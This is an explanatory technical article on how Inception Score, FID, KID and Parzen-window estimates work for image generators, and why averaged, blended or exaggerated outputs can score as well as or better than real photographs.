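# Why Inception Score and FID can reward averaged or blended outputs, and what that says about generative-model metrics

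## What Inception Score and FID compute

Researchers use Inception Score (IS) and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to judge programs that generate images. To compute either one, they run thousands of generated images through Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort photographs into classes, and reduce its outputs to a single number for the whole set. A higher IS is better, and a lower FID is better. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced IS, and *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe FID as the de facto metric for image generation. The experiments in *AdvFD* (2026), a paper on training image generators, still include it alongside Fréchet distances averaged over several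 networks.

Both metrics discard almost everything about the individual images. Under some conditions, which follow from the formulas, a set of averaged pictures, blends or even visual noise can therefore score as well as real photographs, or better.

### Why a generator is hard to judge

A generative model, or generator, is a program that produces new samples meant to resemble real ones. The samples may be text, sound or rows of a table, but IS and FID concern images. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) lists compression, denoising, texture synthesis and filling in missing parts of an image as uses besides making pictures to look at. Real images follow some unknown probability distribution, the generator's output follows another, and training should bring the generator's distribution close to the real one.

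Evaluators can score a classifier one image at a time because each photograph has a correct label, but a generated image has no correct version to check it against. Users want a generator to produce new images, such as a dog that appears in no photograph. They would learn nothing from comparing that dog pixel by pixel with a particular real one, so the comparison has to be between whole sets of images.

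The standard statistical way to compare a model with data is to calculate the likelihood, which is how probable the model makes real images held out of training. Many generators provide no way to calculate it. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the dominant kind of generator when both metrics appeared, uses a neural network to turn a vector of random noise into an image. It can generate any number of images, but, as Barratt and Sharma explain in *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018), it contains no explicit formula for the probability of a given image.

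Where a likelihood exists, it is a poor guide to how the images look. Theis and colleagues show this with an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. A generator that draws 1% of its samples from a good model p and 99% from a model q that produces only white noise has the distribution 0.01p + 0.99q, and nearly all its output is noise. Yet it assigns any real image at least a hundredth of the probability that p does, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln 100, about 4.61. That difference is small, since the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands even on 32-by-32-pixel images. A model can also produce convincing pictures but have a poor likelihood on unseen images, as a lookup table of training images does.

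People can judge generated images instead, but their scores depend on who is judging and how the task is set up. Salimans and colleagues asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell generated images from real ones in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The crowdworkers were right 78.7% of the time, while the researchers were right more than 95% of the time. Annotators also became better at spotting flaws after getting feedback on their mistakes.

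A generator can also fail in two ways. It can lack fidelity, which means that each sample looks real, or coverage, which means that the samples together represent the variety of the real data. A generator that produced one flawless photograph over and over would have fidelity but almost no coverage. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), who call coverage "diversity", point out in *Position* that a metric such as FID can separate good generators from bad ones without showing why a result is bad.

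Fidelity and coverage can also conflict. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round bell curve to data drawn from several bell curves. When they used the criterion equivalent to maximum likelihood, the fitted curve stretched over all the data and put much of its probability outside the support, the region where real data occur. Under either of two other criteria, it covered one part of the data and missed the rest. Current systems show a milder version of this conflict. Yang and colleagues measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. Held-out photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 classes, had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. The generator pMF-L had 0.81 and 0.56, so by these measures its pictures were more typical than the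 photographs but less varied.

### Inception Score

Inception-v3 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For an image x, it outputs a probability for each of 1,000 classes y. These probabilities, written p(y|x), add up to 1. A clear photograph of a container ship should get a probability near 1 for one class and near 0 for the others, while an unrecognisable smear should get small probabilities spread across many classes.

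To compute the score, a researcher obtains p(y|x) for every generated image and then averages the lists, class by class, over the whole set. The average, p(y), describes how the set as a whole divides among the classes. Salimans and colleagues wanted each p(y|x) to concentrate on few classes, as a sign that the image contains a recognisable object, and they wanted p(y) to spread over many, as a sign of variety. They combined the two wishes by measuring how far each image's list departs from the average list. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

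KL = Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / p(y)], summed over the classes y

The divergence is zero when an image's list equals the average and grows as the two move apart. The Inception Score is the exponential of its mean over all the images:

IS = exp(mean over x of KL)

The exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

Suppose a classifier has just two classes, dog and truck, and gives half the images the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9). The average list is (0.5, 0.5), each image has a divergence of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368, and the score is about 1.44. If the classifier is completely sure of every image in both halves, the divergence rises to ln 2 and the score to 2. If the generator produces only images that the classifier is completely sure are dogs, the average list is also (1, 0), so the divergence is zero and the score is 1, the minimum. The score is also 1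 if the generator produces only ambiguous images that each get (0.5, 0.5).

Barratt and Sharma show what the formula amounts to. It helps to define the entropy of a list of probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes share it equally. Now split the logarithm in the KL divergence into ln p(y|x) − ln p(y) and take the mean over images. The term with ln p(y|x) becomes −H(y|x), where H(y|x) is the average entropy of the individual lists. In the other term, p(y|x) averages out to p(y), which leaves H(y), the entropy of the average list. So:

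ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between image and class, which measures how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the class.

The formula limits IS to between 1 and 1,000. H(y|x) cannot fall below zero, and H(y) cannot exceed ln 1,000, the entropy of an even spread over 1,000 classes, so IS cannot exceed 1,000. The entropy of the average list is never smaller than the average of the lists' entropies, so ln IS cannot be negative and IS cannot fall below 1. (Barratt and Sharma note that the most common code uses a version of the network with 1,008 outputs, which would raise the maximum slightly.) One can read the score as the effective number of classes that the network distinguishes in the set.

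Real photographs score far below the ceiling because the network is seldom fully certain. Barratt and Sharma found an average entropy of 1.97 bits per image on the 50,000 held-out images of ImageNet's validation set. An even spread over 1,000 classes has 9.97 bits. The difference is 8 bits, and 2 to the power 8 is 256, so we would expect a score somewhat under 256. Yang and colleagues measured 232.2. But when Barratt and Sharma measured the score directly on the validation images, they got between 63 and 66, depending on the version of the network. They followed the original procedure of scoring ten batches of 5,000 and reporting the mean. Scores from different pipelines are therefore not comparable. Batching alone changes the score. When Barratt and Sharma split 50,000 images into twenty batches, the score fell from 9.91 for all the images together to a mean of 9.81.

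Salimans and colleagues had evidence that the Inception Score tracks human judgement. When they kept only the top 1% of their generated images by this score, annotators' accuracy at spotting fakes fell from 78.7% to 71.4%. They still recommended the score only as a "rough guide".

The Inception Score formula doesn't use real images. Its only connection to them is that the classifier was trained on ImageNet. A set of images scores well if the classifier labels each one confidently and the labels are spread evenly across classes, whatever data the generator was supposed to imitate, so a wrong distribution can outscore the right one.

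### Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel and colleagues wanted to fix Inception Score's lack of comparison with real images. They started from the fact that two distributions are the same if and only if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. Polynomials can serve as the family. The average of a quantity gives its mean, the average of its square adds the variance, the average of its cube adds skewness (lopsidedness), and so on. For practical reasons, Heusel and colleagues stopped after the mean and covariance, so FID measures nothing beyond those two. They also replaced raw pixels with features, the numbers a trained network computes from an image before classifying it.

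The computation goes as follows. Inception-v3's last pooling layer, shortly before the class probabilities, gives 2,048 numbers for each image. The researcher collects these features for a reference set of real images, usually the training set, and for a large sample of generated ones, usually 50,000. For each set the researcher then calculates the mean of every feature, which makes a vector m of 2,048 numbers, and the covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. With 1 for the real set and 2 for the generated set, the Fréchet distance (FD) is:

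FD = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^(1/2))

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power 1/2 is a matrix square root. FID is this quantity computed on Inception-v3 features. The formula gives a squared distance, and papers report that squared value.

With a single feature the matrices shrink to ordinary variances. The second term becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂, where s is the standard deviation, and the whole formula reduces to:

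FD = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Suppose a feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on real images, and mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5 on generated ones. The distance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Most of it comes from the shift in the mean, and the rest from the generated images varying too little.

The matrix form is also sensitive to relations between features. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.8 among the real images and 0 among the generated ones. The one-dimensional formula gives zero for each feature, while the full formula gives 0.42. A generator that got fur and dogs right but put the fur on trucks could therefore, in principle, get a worse FID.

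Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the name and the formula to a 1957 paper in which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet compared two probability distributions by pairing their values to make the average squared gap as small as possible. Mathematicians now usually call the result the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two Gaussian distributions (bell curves, in any number of dimensions), it equals the formula above. For other distributions with the same means and covariances, Wu explains, the formula in general gives only a lower bound on the distance. Heusel and colleagues assumed Gaussian features because the Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance, and so adds the least further structure. Inception-v3 features do not fit this assumption, since they are never negative and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero, as Bińkowski, Sutherland and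 colleagues point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018). An FID of zero therefore means that the means and covariances agree, but the distributions may still differ.

For 50,000 images, the features come to about 102 million numbers. FID reduces these to a mean and a covariance matrix, which together have about 2.1 million distinct entries, and then compares two such summaries to produce one number. If the summaries are equal, the score is perfect, whatever the individual samples look like. Making them equal is called moment matching.

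Heusel and colleagues damaged celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset in six ways: they added noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts with black rectangles, swirled them, turned random pixels black or white, and replaced some portraits with ImageNet photographs. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in all six tests. They also converted the Inception Score into a distance, which should have risen too, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell. The entropy identity suggests one reason, which is that mixing ImageNet photographs with portraits adds new classes and so raises H(y). The Inception Score behaved more regularly when Bińkowski and colleagues ran similar tests, so this objection to it may depend on details of the evaluation, unlike the objection that it doesn't compare generated images with real ones.

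A practical weakness of FID is that it depends on the number of images. Means and covariances estimated from a finite sample contain random error, and because the distance cannot be negative, this error can only raise the FID between two samples of the same distribution. Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training images with its test images, which are real photographs of the same kind. With 10,000 images the estimate was still about 8.1, and it was still falling as the sample grew. They concluded that researchers should compare FID values only when the sample sizes are equal. Even then, the error can differ between generators. They built a 2,048-dimensional example in which FID reliably ranked two models in the wrong order with samples of 50,000.

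For the same reason, a generator's FID is better compared with that of held-out real images than with zero. Yang and colleagues scored ImageNet's 50,000 validation images against the training set, as they would a generator's output, and got an FID of 1.68.

### Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as an alternative that uses the same 2,048 features as FID. For two feature vectors a and b, the similarity is k(a, b) = (a·b/2048 + 1)³, where a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. KID is the average similarity between pairs of generated images, plus the average similarity between pairs of real images, minus twice the average similarity between a generated and a real image. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. Multiplying out the cube produces products of up to three feature values, so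 KID compares skewness as well as the means and covariances that FID compares, but no higher-order statistics. It needs no Gaussian assumption, and its standard estimate is unbiased, meaning that its sampling errors average to zero. On the CIFAR-10 comparison, the estimate was already close to zero with 2,000 images. On CelebA, real test images had a KID of 0.000 and an FID of 2.25, and the best generator that Bińkowski and colleagues trained had a KID of 0.013 and an FID of 20.55.

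### Mixtures, blends and the averages inside a metric

The word "averaging" covers three different operations in discussions of these metrics, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A mixture is a distribution that draws each sample from one of several sources, chosen at random, so no image is combined with another. The generator 0.01p + 0.99q is a mixture because each output comes entirely from the good model p or entirely from the noise q. The damaged CelebA set in which Heusel and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the portraits with ImageNet photographs is also a mixture, since every picture in it remains intact.

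A blend is one output that combines several images, and an average is a blend with equal weights. Heusel and colleagues made blends in their noise test by adding (1 − α) times a portrait to α times a field of random noise, with α up to 0.75. Blending two photographs pixel by pixel gives something like a double exposure. A generator can also blend two images in its internal space by starting from a point between their codes, and the result may look like a sharp picture of some third thing.

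The remaining operation is the metric's own averaging, which does not change the images. Inception Score averages class probabilities to get p(y), FID averages features and their products to get m and S, and KID averages similarities over pairs.

Suppose each image has a single feature, and there are two sources, one that always gives 0 and one that always gives 10. An equal mixture of the two contains zeros and tens, with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, while an equal blend contains only fives, with the same mean but standard deviation 0. A metric that used only the mean would not distinguish between them. The Fréchet distance between them is 25, all of it from the difference in standard deviation. Similarly, in the dog-and-truck example for Inception Score, a mixture of clear dogs and clear trucks has the same average list p(y) as a set of blends that each get (0.5, 0.5). The mixture scores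 2 and the blends score 1 only because H(y|x) differs.

In these toy examples, the second statistic detects the blend. In real networks, the features of a blended photograph are generally not the average of its ingredients' features, so where they fall has to be measured. Heusel and colleagues found that FID penalised both their mixtures and their blends, but the noise and unrelated photographs they used as ingredients shift the statistics a long way. Their result leaves open which other mixtures and blends would keep the metric's averages where real images would put them, or move them in the direction that counts as better.

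## Cluster averages that outscored real digits

In 2015, the year before Inception Score appeared, Theis and colleagues found that averages of handwritten digits could outscore the digits themselves on the Parzen-window estimate. This was then the usual metric for generators whose likelihood nobody could calculate. Like IS and FID, it needs only samples from the generator, and it is simple enough that we can work out why the averages scored higher.

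### The Parzen-window estimate

The estimate replaces the generator with a simpler model that does have a likelihood. Bengio, Yao and Cho (2013), in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, credit the idea to Breuleux and colleagues and give the recipe. The researcher draws a set of samples from the generator and puts a small Gaussian bump on each one, so that the bumps add up to a smooth probability density. The score is the average log-likelihood of held-out test images under that density. For N samples x₁ to x_N, the density at a test image x is:

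f(x) = (1/N) Σ (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here d is the number of pixels and σ is the width of the bumps. The researcher picks the σ that scores highest on a separate validation set. Scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and higher is better. They can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

Breuleux and colleagues advised using at least as many samples as there are training images, but most researchers used 10,000. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) used the estimate to compare their model numerically with other generators. They warned that the estimate had high variance and performed poorly in high dimensions, but knew of no better method.

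### The MNIST scores

The standard test was MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Theis and colleagues added two entries to the table of published scores. One was a set of real training digits, scored as if a generator had produced them, and the other was a set of cluster averages.

| Samples | Parzen score (nats) |
|---|---|
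| k-means averages | 313 |
| GMMN+AE | 282 |
| Real training digits | 243 |
| GAN | 225 |
| Diffusion model | 220 |

Four other generators scored between 121 and 214.

To make the averages, Theis and colleagues used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the training digits into 10,000 clusters of similar images, about six to a cluster. They then averaged each cluster into one picture. Their "generator" picked one of these pictures at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, so the final set held only about 6,300 different images. The generator can produce only the stored pictures, so it is worthless as a probability model, with a true log-likelihood of minus infinity on new digits.

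GMMN+AE also outscored the real digits, but it is a more serious generator. One network produces short codes whose statistics match those of real images' codes, and a second network decodes them into pictures. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015), which introduced GMMN+AE, describes its samples as the most visually appealing of those compared. But the networks' settings were tuned to maximise the Parzen score on validation images, so part of GMMN+AE's lead may come from fitting the metric.

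*Deep Generative Stochastic Networks Trainable by Backprop* (2013) had hinted at the problem two years earlier. It gives a score of 214 for its best generator and only 24 for 10,000 real training digits, and suggests that the generator's samples might be more "prototypical". The samples were a kind of average, since each pixel held the mean of the values the model would have sampled. But the figure of 24 is hard to trust, because it is a tenth of what Theis and colleagues measured and the paper's text calls the generator only "slightly" better than the real digits. If the real digits should have scored 243, the generator scored lower than they did.

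### Why an average lies closer to the data than real data do

Suppose real images have mean μ and covariance matrix S, and take a test image x. A second real image y, drawn independently, has the same mean and covariance. The difference x − y has mean zero and covariance 2S, so the expected squared distance between the two images is 2 Tr S. Now replace y with the average of m independent real images. Averaging leaves the mean where it was but divides the covariance by m, which gives:

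expected |x − average|² = (1 + 1/m) Tr S

When m = 1, the average is a single real image and the expected squared distance is 2 Tr S. It falls to about 1.17 Tr S when m = 6 and approaches Tr S as m grows. Two real digits differ because of both writers' quirks, such as slant and stroke thickness. Averaging removes most of these quirks, so the remaining distance comes mostly from those of the test digit.

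The average of all the digits would still score badly. It is a grey smudge at a squared distance of Tr S from the typical digit, and 10,000 real digits will usually include one that is nearer. K-means avoids this by averaging only similar images. The same algebra applies approximately within a cluster, with the cluster's much smaller covariance in place of S. It is not exact because k-means forms compact clusters, so their members are not quite independent draws.

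A rough calculation shows how much closer the averages had to be. With 784 pixels, the exponential in the formula falls off so steeply that the nearest sample usually supplies most of the sum. If D² is the average squared distance from a test digit to its nearest sample, the score is roughly:

−(d/2) ln(2πσ²) − D²/2σ² − ln N

The best width is then σ² = D²/d. Substituting this gives a gap of (d/2) ln(D₁²/D₂²) between two sets of N samples, which for MNIST is 392 times the logarithm of the ratio of their squared distances. The averages' lead of 70 nats corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2, so they needed to be only 16% closer to the test digits, in squared distance, than the real digits were. (The algebra for six images gives 42%, but that is relative to one random digit, while the Parzen estimate in effect uses the nearest of 10,000.) As a check, the approximation predicts σ = 0.163 for a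 score of 300, and *Information Theoretic-Learning Auto-Encoder* (2016), which reports that score for its own generator, used 0.16.

Theis and colleagues note that decision theory calls a metric an improper scoring function if another distribution can score better than the true one. Averages have an advantage here because the metric measures distance to the nearest sample, so nearest-neighbour metrics used in 2026 may have the same problem.

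Taking more samples doesn't fix the Parzen estimate in practice. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, computed it on MNIST from a million samples and compared it with annealed importance sampling, which moves in small steps from random generator inputs towards those that reproduce a given test image. Both methods almost always underestimate the likelihood, so the higher figure is more accurate. They were compared on a small and a large variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator trained to raise a lower bound on the likelihood. The Parzen estimates were 409 nats for the small VAE and 351 for the large one, while annealed importance sampling gave 705 and 991. The Parzen estimates were hundreds of nats too low and ranked the two models in the wrong order.

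Researchers kept using the metric. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015) cites the warning by Theis and colleagues and calls the available metrics "deeply flawed", but still reports Parzen scores, including 340 on MNIST. *Generative Mixture of Networks* (2017) repeats the warning and reports a score of 308, and *Unpriortized Autoencoder For Image Generation* (2019) still ranked generators this way four years after the k-means result. Scores of 300 and 308 should have alarmed readers because they are well above the 243 of real digits, though they are below the 313 of the stored averages.

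### What exact likelihood leaves out

Exact likelihood doesn't have this fault. No model can have a higher expected log-likelihood on real images than the distribution that produced them, so a model that outputs averages cannot beat that distribution. But likelihood hardly depends on what the samples look like. A mixture of 1% samples from a good model and 99% noise scores at most 4.61 nats below the good model alone. That limit is the same for any image size, while log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of pixels. For a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the loss is at most about 0.002 bits per value. Papers usually print likelihoods to two decimal places, so a model whose output is nearly all noise could appear in a table with an unchanged score.

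Differences that nobody can see may change a model's log-likelihood far more than replacing 99% of its output with noise, which lowers it by less than 7 bits per image. In *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) combined two diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. On CIFAR-10, they used a model with good image quality for most of the denoising and a model with good likelihood for the last 4% of the schedule, where the remaining noise is almost imperceptible. The negative log-likelihood fell from 3.21 to 3.09 bits per value, a drop of about 370 bits per image.

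The lookup table of training images fails in the opposite way, because its samples would look perfect but it gives new images a very low likelihood. Theis and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to whichever image it picks, which makes it a Parzen density again, with real images as the samples and a very small σ. By the approximation above, the nearest of 10,000 stored MNIST digits is at a squared distance of about 24 from a new one (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1). At σ = 0.01, too little noise to notice, the log-likelihood of the new digit is around −117,000 nats.

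Theis and colleagues also combine the two cases by replacing the noise in the 99% component with training images. Nearly every sample then looks real, and the likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. Mixing in training images can therefore make any model's samples realistic with little effect on its likelihood.

Likelihood is no better as a test of whether a single image looks real. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives the example of a coin slightly biased towards heads. The most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, which would make anyone suspect a fault. Models of natural images also tend to give high probability to flat, featureless pictures, and the most probable point of a Gaussian is its mean, so maximising probability again favours averages. Theis sees the same weakness in score distillation, which uses an image model to guide the training of 3D generators.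 It produced blurry scenes until its inventors added a term that in effect also compares each image with alternative explanations.

### Choosing a metric for the use

Theis and colleagues concluded that likelihood, Parzen estimates and the visual quality of samples are largely independent for high-dimensional data, and that researchers should evaluate a model on its intended task. They considered it appropriate to judge samples by eye when the task is generating images, since real images at least do very well on that test. They advised against Parzen estimates unless an application specifically requires them.

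For some tasks, likelihood is the right choice and the noisy mixture is a good model. In lossless compression, an ideal coder uses −log₂ of an image's probability in bits to encode it, so a better likelihood means a smaller file. Using the mixture instead of the good component alone would add at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits per image, which is less than one byte, while the uncompressed 32-by-32 image takes up 3,072 bytes. (Pixels are whole numbers, and a continuous density could get an unlimited score by concentrating on those values, so researchers first add uniform noise to the pixels.) The mixture also works for filling in a missing patch. The prior odds are 99 to 1 that an image from the mixture is noise, but the good component gives the visible part of a real photograph a vastly higher density than the noise component does. This difference outweighs the prior odds, so the good component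 supplies the patch.

Barratt and Sharma therefore think the mixture argument matters only in some applications, and that choosing the model with the highest held-out likelihood works for most. Experiments by Wu and colleagues partly support this view. Of 100 samples from the larger of their two GANs, 37 were ones and only one was a two. This imbalance has little effect on likelihood, since getting a digit's share wrong by a factor of ten lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Yet the GAN's log-likelihood was 364 nats below that of the VAE of the same size. When Wu and colleagues searched for generator inputs that would reproduce particular digits, the VAEs matched them almost perfectly, while the GANs failed on some, including digits from the training set. The GAN's low likelihood reflected styles of handwriting it could not produce, a failure of coverage that people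 looking at its samples could easily miss.

Some researchers still work on likelihood for its own sake. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) calls average log-likelihood the de facto standard for measuring generative image models and reports FID only for completeness. It finds that models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FIDs.

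## Wide distributions and two-class images under Inception Score

The k-means averages outscored real digits on the Parzen estimate because they lay closer to the data. The Inception Score doesn't measure distance to the data, so it can make the opposite error of favouring outputs far from anything real. Barratt and Sharma show this with an example that can be worked out almost by hand.

### A one-dimensional example

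Let each "image" be a single number x. Half of the real data come from class A, a bell curve centred on −1, and half from class B, a bell curve centred on 1. Both curves have a variance of 2, so they overlap heavily. The ideal classifier for these data compares the two densities at x, which gives class B the probability:

p(B|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is 50% at x = 0, 73% at x = 1 and 99.3% at x = 5.

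Every generator in the table below is symmetric around zero, so the two classes are equally common on average and H(y) = ln 2. The entropy identity then gives a score of 2 × exp(−H(y|x)), which depends only on how unsure the classifier is about the typical sample. Barratt and Sharma give the maximum of 2 and state that the true distribution scores lower than the wide ones. The other figures follow from the formula.

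| Generator | Average entropy per sample (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of one A and one B | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| True distribution | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Bell curve N(0, 20) | 0.27 | 1.53 |
| Uniform from −100 to 100 | 0.02 | 1.97 |
| Only −∞ and +∞ | 0 | 2 |

The true distribution scores badly because much of it lies near zero, where the classifier is unsure. The bell curve with variance 20 puts about a quarter of its samples more than 5 away from zero, where only 0.2% of the real data lie, and the classifier is nearly certain about all of them. The uniform generator puts 95% of its samples out there. Its score is easy to check, because the total area under the classifier's entropy curve is π²/3, or about 3.29. Spread over a width of 200, that makes an average of 0.016 nats, and 2 × exp(−0.016) is 1.97. At plus and minus infinity the classifier has no doubt left, so the score reaches its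 maximum. (If the 2 and the 20 are standard deviations instead of variances, the three middle scores become 1.12, 1.76 and 1.94, in the same order.)

A better classifier would not help, since this one is already ideal. Its output depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which does not indicate whether a real sample could occur at that point. At x = 50 both densities are practically zero, but B's is e^50 times A's, so the classifier assigns the number to B with near certainty.

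The top row of the table is an addition to the original example. Averaging a number from A with a number from B gives a narrow bell curve around zero, where the classifier is least sure, and the score drops to 1.10. Averages of many numbers from the same class settle at −1 or 1 and score only slightly higher, at 1.12. So in this example, the kind of output that did well under the Parzen estimate gets a low Inception Score, and exaggerated outputs score higher. Pictures may behave differently, because an average of several similar photographs could be easier to classify than any one of them.

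### Blends with 1,000 classes

In the earlier dog-and-truck example, blends that the classifier split evenly between the two classes got the minimum score of 1. With 1,000 classes the same kind of blend does much better. Suppose each image gets a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, and all classes appear equally often in the set. Then H(y) is ln 1,000, H(y|x) is ln 2, and:

IS = exp(ln 1,000 − ln 2) = 1,000/2 = 500

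A generator could get an Inception Score of 500 with only 500 different images, one for each of 500 pairs of classes. If each image is split evenly among k classes, the score is 1,000/k.

Blending still lowers the score, since unblended images classified with full confidence would score 1,000. But real photographs score lower than the idealised two-class blends, because the classifier is less confident about them. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 331 for real images from ImageNet's training set. The two-class blends would score well above that, and three-class blends would roughly match it at 333.

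A double exposure of a dog and a truck might get a probability of 0.5 for each class, or it might get small probabilities for dozens of classes that resemble neither. Barratt and Sharma measured an average entropy of 6.5 bits in the network's predictions for images of pure random noise, though they did not score blended photographs. If predictions for blends had the same average entropy, the blends could score at most 11. To beat the 234 that *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) reports for held-out photographs, they would need an average entropy below about 2.1 bits, even with the classes perfectly balanced. An even two-way split accounts for 1 bit, which leaves about 1.1 bits for any further uncertainty. It would take an experiment to find out whether pixel blends stay below that limit.

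### Why real photographs score anything from 59 to 377

The 331 of Vashist and colleagues is about five times the 63 to 66 that Barratt and Sharma got for real ImageNet images. Part of the gap comes from the choice of images. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* gives scores for both sets at three sizes:

| Width in pixels | Held-out images | Training images |
|---|---|---|
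| 128 | 166 | 233 |
| 256 | 234 | 377 |
| 512 | 241 | 348 |

Inception was trained on the training images, so it classifies them more confidently than held-out images, and the score increases with confidence. At 256 pixels, this makes the training images' score 61% higher, although both sets are real photographs. Image size also affects the score. *Instance Selection for GANs* (2020) reports 225.9 for the held-out images at 256 pixels and 59.1 at 64 pixels.

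Barratt and Sharma used held-out images, which we would expect to score about 230, but they report 63. Shrunken images could explain the low score, but if the score were 63 because the network could not make the images out, their average entropy should be near 4 bits, and the reported value is 1.97. Using batches of 5,000 should lower the score by roughly 10% at most if the batches are random. The standard deviation between batches was 13% of the mean for ImageNet but only about 1% for CIFAR-10, which suggests another explanation. The validation set has 50 images per class, so if the program read them in class order, each batch of 5,000 would contain only 100 of the 1,000 classes. That would reduce H(y) sharply and make the batches differ. This is a guess, but it fits both the low score and the wide spread.

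### One image per class

*Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) points out that a generator would maximise the score by producing a single high-quality sample for each class. If the classifier assigns each of the 1,000 images to its class with probability 1, the score reaches its maximum of 1,000. Repeating each image 50 times to make up the usual 50,000 samples would not change the score.

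*Poolformer* (2025), a paper on models for long sequences, takes the maximum score to mean that the samples are sharp and spread evenly over all classes, which it calls good diversity. The one-image-per-class generator meets both conditions, yet for each dog class it shows one breed in one pose against one background. The score measures only variety between classes. Real photographs also vary widely within each class and include awkward views that lower the classifier's confidence, so they score lower.

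*Instance Selection for GANs* notes that generators can therefore surpass real data on the Inception Score, often with proportionally lower diversity.

### Images optimised for the score

Salimans and colleagues warned in 2016 that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples, images altered so that a network misclassifies them. Barratt and Sharma optimised it directly, starting with an image of random noise and one of the 1,000 classes. They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the probability of that class, then moved every value by 0.001 in the better direction. After 100 such steps, they output the image and went on to the next class. The resulting images scored 986 but still looked like noise.

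Starting instead from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 produced altered images that scored about 900 but looked no more natural than before the changes. The highest reported scores at the time were around 10, nearly all for CIFAR-10 generators.

Nobody would publish such images as a serious result. Barratt and Sharma were more worried about indirect optimisation, in which researchers use the score to decide when to stop training or which design to keep. They expected this to push generators in the same direction, but they had not measured the effect and thought it would take a long time to matter.

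A more recent experiment raised the Inception Score by selecting images, without changing the model. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a diffusion model generate many candidates for each image and kept the one to which Inception-v3 gave the highest probability of the intended class. The more candidates they tried, the higher the score rose. It also rose when they repeated the search with classifiers based on two other networks. But the classifiers judged one image at a time, and the selected images became much less varied, to the point of mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of output. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". Unlike the altered noise, every selected image was an ordinary output of a good generator, but the score still rose as coverage fell, as expected from the one-image-per-class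 argument.

### Other networks and other datasets

The score also depends on details of the classifier that have nothing to do with the generator. Barratt and Sharma scored the same real images with three versions of the Inception network, whose accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score of CIFAR-10 images | Score of ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v2, TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.2 | 63.0 |
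| Inception-v3, Torch | 77.2% | 9.7 | 63.7 |
| Inception-v3, Keras | 77.7% | 10.9 | 65.9 |

Inception Scores on CIFAR-10 differ by 11.5% between the two versions of Inception-v3. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) lists scores of 8.09, 8.25, 8.37, 8.42 and 8.59 for the five best generators that used CIFAR-10's labels. The highest is only 6% above the lowest, so switching versions could change a score by more than several published improvements combined.

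This matters less if everyone uses the same network, because a shift that affects all generators equally doesn't change their ranking. Barratt and Sharma measured only real images, so we can't tell from their results whether the ranking would change. Researchers also did not all use the same procedure. *Object-Centric Image Generation from Layouts* (2020) found that papers on its task had used between three and five batches of images, that fewer batches gave better scores for every method, and that one paper had used a different kind of network. Barratt and Sharma proposed calculating p(y) once from the whole set and leaving out the exponential, which removes the effect of batching but not the effect of the network.

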